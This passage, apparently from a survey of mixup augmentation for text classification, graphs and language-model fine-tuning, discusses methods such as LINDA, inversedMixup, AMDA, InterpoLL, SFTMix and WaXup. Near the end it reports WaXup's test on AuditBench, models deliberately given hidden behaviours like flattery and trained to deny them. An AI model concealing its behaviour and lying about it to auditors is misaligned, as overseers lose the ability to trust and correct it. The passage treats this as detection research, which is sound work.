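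This label suits topics, because a text can be one third about surfing and two thirds about machine learning. It suits opinions less well, since two enthusiastic words can outweigh four mild ones. WordMix also loses the connection between words, so a reader could no longer tell whether "dull" described the film or the plot.

Two joined texts can be longer than a network accepts. The film reviews in IMDB, one of the six datasets, average 234 words, and the experiments limited BERT to 250 tokens. If two such reviews were joined end to end, the limit would cut off most of the second. Shuffling the sentences of both reviews together first avoids this, because sentences from each then appear near the start.

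With ten training examples per class, the best method that changed the labels beat training without augmentation by 2 to 15 points across the six datasets. With 2,500 examples per class, the gain was between 0.1 and 1 point. These figures overstate what a user who picked one method in advance would gain, because each is the best result from several methods. Blending the classes that the network currently confuses most, instead of random ones, added about one more point. In a separate test with ten examples per class, the best version of SentMix gained 4.3 points on average, compared with 3.6 for inserting random characters into the text without changing the label.

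### Writing a sentence between two others

Kim and colleagues trained a language model, LINDA, to blend two sentences into one that people can read. They required its output to resemble both originals, the first more when λ is large and the second more when λ is small, and usually to differ from both.

LINDA starts from BART, a pretrained network with an encoder, which turns a sentence into one vector per token, and a decoder, which writes a sentence from such vectors. To blend sentences of lengths $L_a$ and $L_b$, it first chooses a target length:

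$$\tilde{L} = \lceil \lambda L_a + (1-\lambda) L_b \rceil$$

For the two film reviews and λ = 0.7, the blended length is 2.6, rounded up to 3. LINDA resizes each review's list of vectors to three positions. Each position takes a weighted average of the review's original vectors, with the most weight on those at a matching place in the sentence. The second position, for example, corresponds to place 2.67 in "the plot is dull", between "plot" and "is". This resizing replaces the padding in wordMixup. LINDA then blends the two resized lists, and the decoder writes a sentence from the result.

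The team trained LINDA on a million pairs of sentences from Wikipedia, with this loss for each pair:

$$-\lambda \ln p(x_a \mid x_a, x_b, \lambda) - (1-\lambda)\ln p(x_b \mid x_a, x_b, \lambda)$$

Minimising this loss alone doesn't train the model to interpolate. The loss is lowest when the model returns the first sentence with probability λ, the second with probability 1 − λ, and never anything new. Kim and colleagues therefore hid 10% of the input words, added noise to the encoder's vectors and penalised their size. This packs the sentences' vectors close together, so that a point between two of them is more likely to correspond to a sensible sentence.

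LINDA mixed a review that praised a film's "perfect quiet pace" and its message with another that called the plot contrived, and at λ = 0.5 it wrote "The plot is both perfect and cliched in its message". It can also lose the content completely. Given two fragments of film reviews, it wrote "The film was released in the United States on October 2, 2019". This typical Wikipedia sentence expresses no opinion, so any mixture of the two reviews' labels is wrong.

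Kim and colleagues compared the usual mixed label with one predicted by a classifier trained on the original data. The mixed label was better on TREC, where it gave 91.6% on the 47 question types, against 90.1% for the predicted label and 87.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. Predicted labels were better on both sets of film reviews and on all three sentence-pair tasks, such as RTE, where mixed labels sometimes hurt performance. LINDA blends the first sentences of two pairs and, separately, the second sentences, so whether one new sentence follows from the other depends on details that neither original label describes.

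Kim and colleagues tried three ways of labelling and reported the best result for each dataset, which favours LINDA over the methods it was compared with. Even so, with full training data, LINDA gained at most 0.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning on TREC with 6 question types and on both film-review datasets.

### Decoding a mixed embedding with a language model

*inversedMixup* blends sentence vectors from a classifier and uses a large language model to turn each blend into a sentence. In the main experiments, the classifier $M$ is BERT and the language model is LLaMA-3 with 8 billion weights. The two models represent text with different vectors, so a small layer, the adaptor $A$, converts BERT's vector into one that LLaMA can take as input in place of a word. Training has three stages.

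The first stage uses a large collection of unlabelled text. BERT turns each sentence $x$ into a vector, and the adaptor learns to convert it so that LLaMA can reproduce the sentence:

$$\min_{A}\ \sum_x -\ln P_{\text{LLaMA}}\big(x \mid A(M(x))\big)$$

Only the adaptor changes in this stage.

The second stage uses the task's labelled examples. BERT trains on them as an ordinary classifier, which changes its vectors, so the adaptor has to train again on the same texts, and the two alternate. Without this stage, accuracy on AG News, a set of news articles to sort by topic, fell from 77.7% to 56.4% with one example per class, well below the 70.1% reached without any augmentation. With the full training set of 5,000 articles, leaving the stage out made almost no difference.

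In the third stage, the method blends the vectors of two labelled examples and asks LLaMA for the sentence that the blend represents:

$$\tilde{h} = \lambda M(x_i) + (1-\lambda)M(x_j), \qquad \tilde{x} = \text{LLaMA}\big(A(\tilde{h})\big)$$

BERT then trains on the new sentences together with the original ones.

Because the blends become readable, one can check whether the mixed label fits them. The paper calls a mismatch "inside" intrusion if the sentence's true class is one of the two original classes, and "outside" intrusion if it is another. In one example, an even blend of a question about what the Milky Way is and a question about the year of Mercury's discovery became "What is the name of this planet?" The originals ask for a description and a number, but the new question asks for the name of a thing, so the intrusion is outside. Outside intrusion can also happen when one sentence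 dominates the blend. A 90/10 blend of a question about which state has a certain motto and one about Elvis Presley's age became a question about the motto of the US Air Force. The new question asks for neither a place nor a number.

The team took 100 generated TREC questions and asked GPT-4o whether the mixed label fitted each one. Manifold intrusion was common, but less so when one of the two questions dominated the blend. The paper describes this as the first direct evidence of intrusion in text.

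The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a TREC question nearly always asks for one kind of answer, so a label of half "place" and half "thing" hardly ever fits. Inside intrusion is therefore almost guaranteed in this test. Only outside intrusion meets the stricter definition that Sohn and colleagues used for images, in which a blend falls into a third class.

The test also evaluates sentences generated by LLaMA, which produces a fluent question from almost any vector. In ordinary hidden-layer mixup, the classifier receives only the blended vector, which may lie far from every real example. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* suggests that this is usually true for photographs. The test therefore shows that mixed labels are often wrong for decoded sentences, but it does not show that intrusion harms ordinary text mixup.

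The remedy is to have LLaMA assign each new sentence a single class from a list of classes with short descriptions. In tests with λ fixed, LLaMA's labels gave higher accuracy than mixed labels at every value of λ. The next table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs. Yahoo is a dataset of questions to sort into ten topics. "LLM-Mix" just prompts the language model to mix two sentences into one.

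| Dataset | Training examples | No augmentation | Embedding mixup | LLM-Mix | inversedMixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 1 per class | 47.7 | 51.6 | 44.2 | 54.9 |
| Yahoo | 10 per class | 62.1 | 64.0 | 61.8 | 65.6 |
| Yahoo | 5,000 in total | 69.1 | 67.9 | 69.4 | 70.3 |
| TREC | 1 per class | 36.8 | 37.7 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| TREC | 10 per class | 72.2 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 74.1 |
| TREC | 4,906 in total | 96.0 | 95.7 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
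| AG News | 1 per class | 70.1 | 76.4 | 57.5 | 77.7 |
| AG News | 10 per class | 83.6 | 83.9 | 76.6 | 84.9 |
| AG News | 5,000 in total | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.3 | 89.7 |

Embedding mixup helped when there were few examples but did slightly worse than no augmentation on all three full training sets. inversedMixup beat it in every row, but with one example per class the spread between runs was 3 to 8 points. Its lead over embedding mixup was statistically significant in five of the nine settings with 1, 5 or 10 examples per class. Simply asking for a mixed sentence did worse than no augmentation in all six of the small settings above, so controlling the blend through λ seems to help.

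It is less clear how much of the gain comes from correcting intrusion. If wrong labels were the main problem, better labels should help more, but labelling with GPT-4o instead of LLaMA never raised accuracy by more than 0.2 points. With one example per class on AG News, the switch lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 69.4%, slightly below that of training without augmentation.

Part of the benefit may also come from the language model's outside knowledge. With one example per class, BERT has hardly any information about what counts as a question about a place, while LLaMA receives a description of each class and can already interpret it. Training BERT on new sentences that LLaMA labels, but that come from unmixed vectors, would separate this effect from the effect of mixing, but the experiments don't include that comparison.

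*LM-mixup* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) keeps mixup's name but drops both the mixing coefficient and the soft label. It trains a language model with 1.5 billion weights to merge 2 to 20 weak texts on the same topic, such as shallow or badly spelled question-and-answer pairs, into one better text. The model learns first from part of a set of 144,000 constructed examples, then from a reward weighted 50% on quality, 40% on similarity to a good reference text and 10% on using the right format.

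Deng and colleagues report that other language models learned as much from about 10,000 merged and good original texts as from the full pool of 300,000. On a five-point quality scale, the merged texts averaged 3.66, against 3.37 for those that GPT-4o-mini wrote. The reward was designed to approximate such ratings, so the scale favours their model. The method doesn't train a network to behave smoothly between two examples, so mixup's theory doesn't apply to it.

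### Graphs

Other kinds of data also have no obvious midpoint between two examples. A graph, for instance, is a set of points with links between some of them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Two graphs can have different numbers of points, and nothing determines which point in one corresponds to which in the other.

*G-Mixup* (2022) therefore mixes the classes and not the individual graphs. For each class it estimates a table $W$ of the probabilities that two points are linked, blends the tables of two classes, and draws new graphs from the blend:

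$$\tilde{W} = \lambda W_1 + (1-\lambda)W_2, \qquad A_{ij} = 1 \text{ with probability } \tilde{W}_{ij}$$

Here $A_{ij} = 1$ means that points $i$ and $j$ are linked. If two kinds of points are linked 80% of the time in one class and 20% in the other, a blend with weight λ = 0.7 on the first class links them 62% of the time. The labels are blended in the same proportion.

*G-Mixup* argues that intrusion is extremely unlikely, because a new graph would have to be identical to an existing one with a different label. A graph of 20 points has 190 possible links, so if each is as likely to be present as absent, any particular graph has a probability of $2^{-190}$. But a blended graph can also have the wrong label because it looks like a typical graph of a third class, and this calculation doesn't cover that case.

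## What mixing does for language models on unfamiliar text and in text generation

In ordinary text classification, mixing raises accuracy mainly when labelled examples are scarce, though it often improves calibration even when labels are plentiful. On unfamiliar text, the gains depend heavily on which examples a method mixes. In text generation, researchers have so far tried mixing only on fairly small models.

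### Accuracy and confidence on familiar text

In *MixUp Training Leads to Reduced Overfitting and Improved Calibration*, Zhang and Vaidya (2021) fine-tuned BERT with mixup applied to the word embeddings, a randomly chosen layer, or the final sentence vector. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with mixing at a random layer on film reviews (IMDB) and news topics (AG News). Accuracy and calibration error are percentages averaged over five runs.

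| Dataset | Training examples | Accuracy, ERM | Accuracy, mixup | Calibration error, ERM | Calibration error, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25,000 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| IMDB | 32 | 68.2 | 72.3 | 29.0 | 3.4 |
| AG News | 120,000 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| AG News | 32 | 81.9 | 82.3 | 9.9 | 4.8 |

With the full training sets, no form of mixing improved accuracy by more than 0.3 points, but with 32 film reviews, mixing at a random layer improved it by 4.1 points. Calibration improved in every row. The network trained with mixup on 32 reviews was only 72% accurate, but it was better calibrated than the ERM network trained on 25,000.

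On harder tasks, mixup again affected accuracy and calibration differently. On the sentence-pair task RTE, mixing sentence vectors left accuracy at 63.8% but cut the calibration error from 27.6% to 20.8%. Sun and colleagues had gained 3.6 points on RTE, but they used mixup only in the second half of training. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognise grammatical sentences, mixing word embeddings or hidden layers lowered the score slightly. This is unsurprising, since averaging words by position scrambles grammar.

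Small implementation choices can matter more than mixing itself. In a test with 64 training sentences, Zhang and Vaidya found that embedding mixup reached 82% accuracy when they padded each pair to the length of its longer sentence, but between 68% and 74% when they padded every sentence to the length of the longest in the dataset.

*inversedMixup* tests mixup alongside four other simple ways to augment text, including random word changes and translation into another language and back (back-translation). With 1, 5 or 10 examples per class on three datasets, mixup had the highest accuracy of the five in eight of nine settings. With the full training sets, it was less accurate than back-translation on all three datasets.

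### Texts altered to fool the network

Some attacks on text classifiers replace words with synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. TextFooler, a widely used attack program, needs only the classifier's predictions. The usual defence is to alter training texts in the same way, keep their original labels and train on them too. But the number of possible altered texts grows exponentially with the length of the original, so the training set can include only a tiny share of them.

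Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, combined this defence with mixup in a method called AMDA. It adds the altered texts to the training set and then blends random pairs from the enlarged set, so it may blend an original with another original or with an altered text. It blends the pairs in one of BERT's upper layers and adds the loss on the blends to the ordinary loss.

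The team first showed that a common test of such defences is unreliable. In that test, the attacker alters texts to fool one network, and researchers reuse the same texts on every other network. The team fine-tuned RoBERTa, a network similar to BERT, again with a different random seed and no defence. Its accuracy was about 77% on the reused IMDB reviews but about 3% when the attacker targeted it directly. The team therefore attacked every network separately. The table gives accuracy in per cent under TextFooler. In the last two columns, the first figure is for blending every token's vector and the second for blending only the vector that represents the whole text.

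| Network and dataset | No defence | Altered texts only | Mixup only | AMDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 6.4 | 12.5 | 21.1 / 22.3 | 51.8 / 49.2 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 5.4 | 9.7 | 11.0 / 8.3 | 13.8 / 16.8 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 25.5 | 44.6 | 26.6 / 22.6 | 56.3 / 51.3 |
| BERT, IMDB | 1.6 | 3.1 | 0.0 / 2.7 | 4.5 / 17.4 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 3.5 / 4.6 | 13.2 / 17.4 |

AMDA scored highest in every row. Its largest gain by far was from 6.4% to 51.8%, and in the other rows its better version gained between 11 and 31 points. Mixup alone helped clearly only on IMDB with RoBERTa. This is expected because blends of two unaltered reviews cover few unusual synonyms, whereas blends of a review and an altered one cover the space between them.

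Most of these gains are too large to be chance. In four fine-tuning runs without a defence, RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler ranged from 1.8% to 6.4%. Under a second attack, PWWS, it ranged from 16% to 28%, so small differences there could be chance. The IMDB test also has only 488 reviews.

AMDA trained the network on altered texts from the same attack program later used to test it, so the results don't show protection against new kinds of attack. Some of the tests may also have been unfair. To fool the AMDA version of RoBERTa on IMDB, PWWS had to replace 60% of the words it attacked, compared with 37% without a defence, and a review with that many substitutions may no longer express its original opinion.

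### Weakening shortcuts in text

A network can rely on shortcuts in text, just as it can recognise a duck in a photo by the water behind it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing*, give the example of a question that asks for a date, about a passage that contains only one. A network can answer correctly by picking out that date, without understanding the question or the passage.

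A well-known case is MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the network must predict whether the second sentence follows from the first. When it does, the two sentences usually share many words, so word overlap predicts the answer. But word overlap fails on pairs like "the nurse thanked the doctor" and "the doctor thanked the nurse". The HANS test set tests for this weakness.

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, use mixing to weaken such shortcuts without group labels. Their method, InterpoLL, works as follows:

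1. Train a small network, TinyBERT, with ERM. Small networks rely heavily on shortcuts.
2. Mark the training examples that it gets wrong as minority examples and the rest as majority examples.
3. For each majority example $x_i$ in a batch, draw a random minority example $x_j$ of the same class, and draw λ evenly between 0.5 and 1.
4. Blend the main network's sentence vectors for the two and keep the label:

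$$z_i = \lambda f(x_i) + (1-\lambda) f(x_j), \qquad \tilde{y}_i = y_i$$

5. Leave minority examples unblended and update the weights as usual.

A majority example with high word overlap gets up to half of its vector from a same-class example on which the shortcut fails. Like LISA's same-class rule, this mixing changes the misleading feature but not the label.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent on shifted test data or minority groups, with BERT as the main network. JTT doesn't blend examples. It trains a first network and then gives more weight to the examples that network got wrong. FEVER is a fact-checking task, and QQP involves judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Both have test sets in which the usual shortcuts fail. The Amazon score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile.

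| Test | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | Mixup | LISA | InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (HANS) | 62.4 | 71.8 | 72.5 | 69.3 | 72.2 | 75.6 |
| FEVER | 55.9 | 62.3 | 64.1 | – | – | 68.7 |
| QQP | 33.8 | 52.5 | 52.9 | – | – | 56.9 |
| CivilComments, minority groups | 63.5 | 69.9 | 69.5 | 66.9 | 70.7 | 73.9 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 52.4 | 53.9 | 55.2 |

Average accuracy on the first three tasks was 50.7% for ERM, 63.2% for group DRO and 67.1% for InterpoLL. On ordinary test data the averages were 87.8%, 87.1% and 87.4%, so InterpoLL lost very little accuracy on familiar text. It beat group DRO on each of the three tasks by more than the spread between runs. Vanilla mixup gained 6.9 points on HANS and 3.4 on CivilComments but lost 1.4 on Amazon.

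Korakakis and colleagues also tested a shift to new sources of text with GLUE-X, a benchmark in which a model is trained on one dataset for a task and tested on others. ERM averaged 69.3%, mixup 69.4% and InterpoLL 72.4%, with gains on all six tasks. Yang and colleagues reported in 2023 that the best pretrained model on GLUE-X at the time scored 74.6% and people scored 80.1%. InterpoLL's gain on BERT was therefore small compared with the gap to human accuracy.

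The improvement did not shrink in larger networks. Across eight networks with about 340 million to 3 billion weights, InterpoLL added between 5.4 and 6.7 points to average accuracy on five shifted test sets. The networks included GPT-2 models, which share the decoder-only design of today's chatbots. The average accuracy of T5-3B, the largest network, rose from 70.8% to 77.3%. Current language models are far larger, so these results don't show whether they would also benefit.

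### How much of InterpoLL's gain comes from mixing

Like selective mixup on images, InterpoLL changes the proportions of the training data. Suppose 10% of a class are minority examples. On average, a quarter of each majority example's vector comes from a minority partner, so minority examples supply 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 32.5% of the classifier's input. Korakakis and colleagues describe this as implicit data augmentation that makes the distribution more even.

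The InterpoLL experiments don't include Teney and colleagues' control for selective mixup, which trains on the chosen pairs without blending them and would show how much the blending adds. The nearest substitute is JTT, which also looks for examples that a first network gets wrong but only reweights them. It averaged 62.2% on the three tasks, achieving 70% of InterpoLL's gain over ERM. The other 4.9 points may come from blending, or from differences in how each method finds and weights the minority examples.

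The ablations are consistent with both explanations. Mixing in the opposite direction, so that minority examples take on features of majority ones, lowered accuracy on HANS. This would also cut the minority share in the example above from 10% to 7.5%. Mixing examples from different classes worked less well than mixing examples from the same class. Drawing λ from the whole range between 0 and 1, or from two Beta distributions, worked much less well than keeping the majority example's weight above one half.

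The choice of small network made little difference. Using the main network's own mistakes after two epochs to find minority examples gave a score of 75.3% on HANS, compared with 75.6% for the standard version. The alternatives all found more than 92% of the known minority examples.

Two of the paper's other claims are weaker. The first is that InterpoLL reduces the shortcut information in the network's features. This was tested by measuring how easily a second model can extract three shortcuts from those features. ERM scored 2.9, 2.5 and 2.7, and InterpoLL scored 2.7, 2.5 and 2.5, with a spread of 0.2 to 0.3 between runs. Most competing methods made the shortcuts easier to extract, but InterpoLL scored about the same as ERM. InterpoLL probably changes how the classifier uses the features more than what they contain.

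The second claim concerns wrong labels. With 5% of the training labels wrong, InterpoLL had 62.8% average accuracy on CivilComments, while ERM fell from 85.2% to 44.3%. Random guessing would give 50% on this two-class task, and 5% wrong labels should not push a network below that. The drop is more likely due to a fault in the experiment than to a particular weakness of ERM.

### Mixing the next word

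A language model writes text one token at a time, and in training the label at each position is the next token. Mixup can use the same kind of label, with a 70/30 blend of two examples putting 70% of the label on one next token and 30% on the other. A chat model first learns from large amounts of raw text, then trains on pairs of instructions and good responses, a stage called instruction tuning.

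In text generation, each next word depends on all the words before it, so blending two texts confuses the context of both. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) give this in *The Art of Mixology* as the reason text mixup remains largely limited to classification.

SFTMix, from Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SFTMix*, avoids the problem by letting the model read each response separately and blending only the final hidden states. It has three steps:

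1. Fine-tune a reference copy of the model and save several versions during training. Measure how well each version predicts every response, and average the results to get the model's confidence in that response. Split the dataset into a confident half and an unconfident half.
2. Pair a confident with an unconfident example. At each position $n$, blend the two hidden states and the two next-word labels, and stop at the end of the shorter response:

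$$\tilde{z}_n = \lambda z_n^{c} + (1-\lambda) z_n^{u}, \qquad \tilde{y}_n = \lambda y_n^{c} + (1-\lambda) y_n^{u}$$

3. Train on the ordinary next-word loss for all examples, plus 0.2 times the loss on the blends.

Xiao and colleagues argue that a model tends to overfit examples it is sure of and has trouble generalising from the others. The 50 examples that Llama-3.1-8B was most confident about were mostly grammar corrections. Of the 50 it was least confident about, 56% asked for creative writing, such as a name for an online shop, and the rest were noisy or unanswered instructions.

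As in senMixup, a blend's raw scores are the weighted average of the two originals' scores. Suppose the model scores the confident position's next word 8 points above the other's at the confident position, and scores the unconfident position's next word 2 points above the other's at the unconfident position. In an even blend, the confident position's word then leads by (8 − 2)/2 = 3 points, although the label is split equally. Reducing the loss on the blend therefore lowers the 8-point lead and raises the 2-point lead. This fits the team's measurement that SFTMix narrowed the spread of Llama's confidence across the training set by 7%.

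The table gives scores on two benchmarks in which GPT-4 judges a model's answers. MT-Bench scores are grades out of 10 for conversations. AlpacaEval-2 scores are the length-corrected percentage of cases in which the judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer.

| Model | Training set | MT-Bench, ordinary | MT-Bench, SFTMix | AlpacaEval-2, ordinary | AlpacaEval-2, SFTMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
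| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca, 52,000 | 4.36 | 4.58 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca, 52,000 | 4.62 | 4.91 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Alpaca, 52,000 | 6.19 | 6.52 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UltraChat, 200,000 | 5.60 | 5.81 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraChat, 200,000 | 5.23 | 5.43 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tulu 3, 939,000 | 5.61 | 6.00 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Tulu 3, 939,000 | 4.97 | 5.35 | 11.2 | 11.9 |

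SFTMix scored higher in all seven comparisons on both benchmarks. The team averages scores over five rounds of judging but does not report how much they vary between training runs. In a separate comparison, human judges preferred SFTMix's answers 42.5% of the time and those of ordinary tuning 26.5%. Better data helped more than mixing did. Replacing Alpaca with the filtered UltraChat set raised Llama's MT-Bench score by 1.24, while mixing on Alpaca raised it by 0.22.

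In a medical test, the team tuned Llama and Mistral on 263,000 medical examples and tested them on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Llama's average accuracy was 59.8% without tuning, 60.7% with ordinary tuning and 62.1% with SFTMix. Mistral's was 53.4%, 54.3% and 56.0%.

These benchmarks use prompts from outside the training sets, but none is a controlled test of out-of-distribution generalisation. Such a test would also need to measure each method's accuracy on familiar data, to show whether mixing narrows the gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar data.

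### Does the confidence split matter?

Xiao and colleagues conclude that splitting by confidence is crucial. When they split by quality instead, they replaced half of the Alpaca responses with better ones from GPT-4 and mixed the good half with the poor half. This lowered the MT-Bench score from 5.54 to 5.45 and the AlpacaEval-2 score from 12.0 to 11.2. They attribute the failure to the heavy overlap in the model's confidence between the two halves.

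None of the six analyses pairs examples at random, so they don't show how much the split adds to plain mixing. The test with GPT-4 responses could also mean that mixing helps less when half the training data is already good. Given how the blended loss affects the scores, it would also be useful to compare mixing with a simpler penalty on confidence, such as label smoothing.

The weight of the blended loss affects the results. Giving it equal weight with the ordinary loss raised Llama's MT-Bench score from 4.36 to 4.41 but lowered its AlpacaEval-2 score from 8.7 to 8.3. Training on blends alone moved both scores further, to 4.51 and 7.3. RegMixup uses the same combination of an ordinary and a blended loss for images.

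The split requires an extra round of fine-tuning, but this can be done with a much smaller model, Gemma-2B. The MT-Bench score was 4.56 with Gemma-2B as the reference, compared with 4.58 with another copy of Llama. SFTMix also worked with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

### Mixing different tasks

*MDIT* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2025) creates new examples by blending ones from different tasks, using general instructions (Alpaca), school maths problems (GSM8K) and programming requests (CodeAlpaca). It pairs examples of similar length from two of these sets and averages their word embeddings and their next-word labels. It then groups the original and blended examples into clusters and trains on those nearest the cluster centres.

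Unlike SFTMix, MDIT gives the model blended text as input, so the problem of confused context applies to it directly. Its main experiments also use α = 8, so most blends are fairly even. An average of a maths problem and a programming request is unlikely to correspond to any real task, so MDIT may work more by adding noise than by creating new tasks.

The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on four benchmarks covering science questions, maths and two sets of programming problems. The best competing method either selects training examples or has a language model rewrite them.

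| Model | Before tuning | Best competing method | MDIT | MDIT without clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 13.4 | 14.7 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 27.2 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 30.4 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 30.8 | 34.3 | 34.7 | 34.4 |

The lead over the best competitor is 0.4 to 1.0 points, and clustering adds at most 0.4. The fairest comparison for mixing is with ordinary tuning on the same data, which Li and colleagues report for the 7B model. Mixing raised the model's average from 26.9% to 27.9% with 10,000 examples, from 27.1% to 28.6% with 20,000, from 28.4% to 29.1% with 40,000, and from 29.5% to 30.4% with 80,000.

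Differences of this size may be noise. At α = 8, the 1.3B model averaged 15.7% in the main experiment but 15.0% in a separate comparison of α values, and its maths score was 29.2% in the first and 21.8% in the second. If the two experiments used the same settings, as the description suggests, then results vary between runs by about as much as MDIT's gains. This variation also casts doubt on the ablation of task pairs, in which leaving out blends of general instructions and maths lowered the maths score by 8.4 points.

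The four benchmarks differ from the three training sets, so the models were tested on unfamiliar questions. But as with SFTMix, no experiment varies how much the test data differ from the training data.

### How far training of language models uses mixing

Published work on mixing in language models covers fine-tuning of models with up to 14 billion weights. Xiao and colleagues say limited computing power kept them from testing larger models, and they suggest pretraining on raw text for later work. In image classification, by contrast, mixup is part of standard training recipes.

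Two papers from 2026 use mixing in language models for other purposes. Chen and colleagues, who explained why text mixup rarely goes beyond classification, use mixing to protect private data. A user with a weak computer runs the first and last layers of a model, and a server runs the layers in between. The user blends the hidden states of a private text with those of other texts, using secret mixing weights, and sends only the blends. When the server returns its results, the user approximately reverses the blending and computes the loss for the private text with its original labels.

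Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, apply mixup to whole models. The Google DeepMind team trains an "introspector", a small set of extra weights that one adds to a fine-tuned model so that it can describe what it learned during fine-tuning. Each training example is a fine-tuned model together with a description of its task. Such examples are expensive, so the team creates more by averaging the weights of two models:

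$$\tilde{\theta} = \lambda\theta_i + (1-\lambda)\theta_j$$

This works because averaging models fine-tuned from the same starting point usually produces a working model that behaves partly like each of them. For short descriptions, the introspector trains on the weighted sum of the losses for the two originals, as in ordinary mixup. For longer ones, a language model merges the two descriptions into one.

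The hardest test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 billion weights each. These models had been given hidden behaviours, such as flattery, and trained to deny them when asked. The introspector learned from 520 other models with different behaviours and training methods, so AuditBench tested it on shifted data. Without mixing, it memorised the 520 models within 300 training steps and then got slightly worse. With 75% blended models, it kept improving, and the share of answers that identified the hidden behaviour rose by 4.7 points, from about 15% to 20%.

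The gain depended on the kind of shift. It was 7.3 points for one of the four ways of hiding a behaviour but 0.4 for the hardest to detect, where the introspector had hardly helped before mixing.

A second benchmark used models fine-tuned on 987 language tasks, with descriptions graded from 1 to 5. The team varied the LoRA rank, which sets how many weights fine-tuning adds. After training on rank-1 models, the introspector's grade rose from 3.95 to 4.24 on new rank-1 models and from 3.89 to 4.19 on rank-64 models, so the gain was about the same with and without the change in rank. These models were new, but the introspector had already seen descriptions of their tasks.

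In the same benchmark, adding random noise to the fine-tuned weights did not help, and rescaling them at random helped only slightly. The benefit seems to come from blending real models and not just from varying the input. Boëlle and colleagues also note that blends recombine the behaviours of existing models and can't supply one that none of them has, a limit mixup also has on images.
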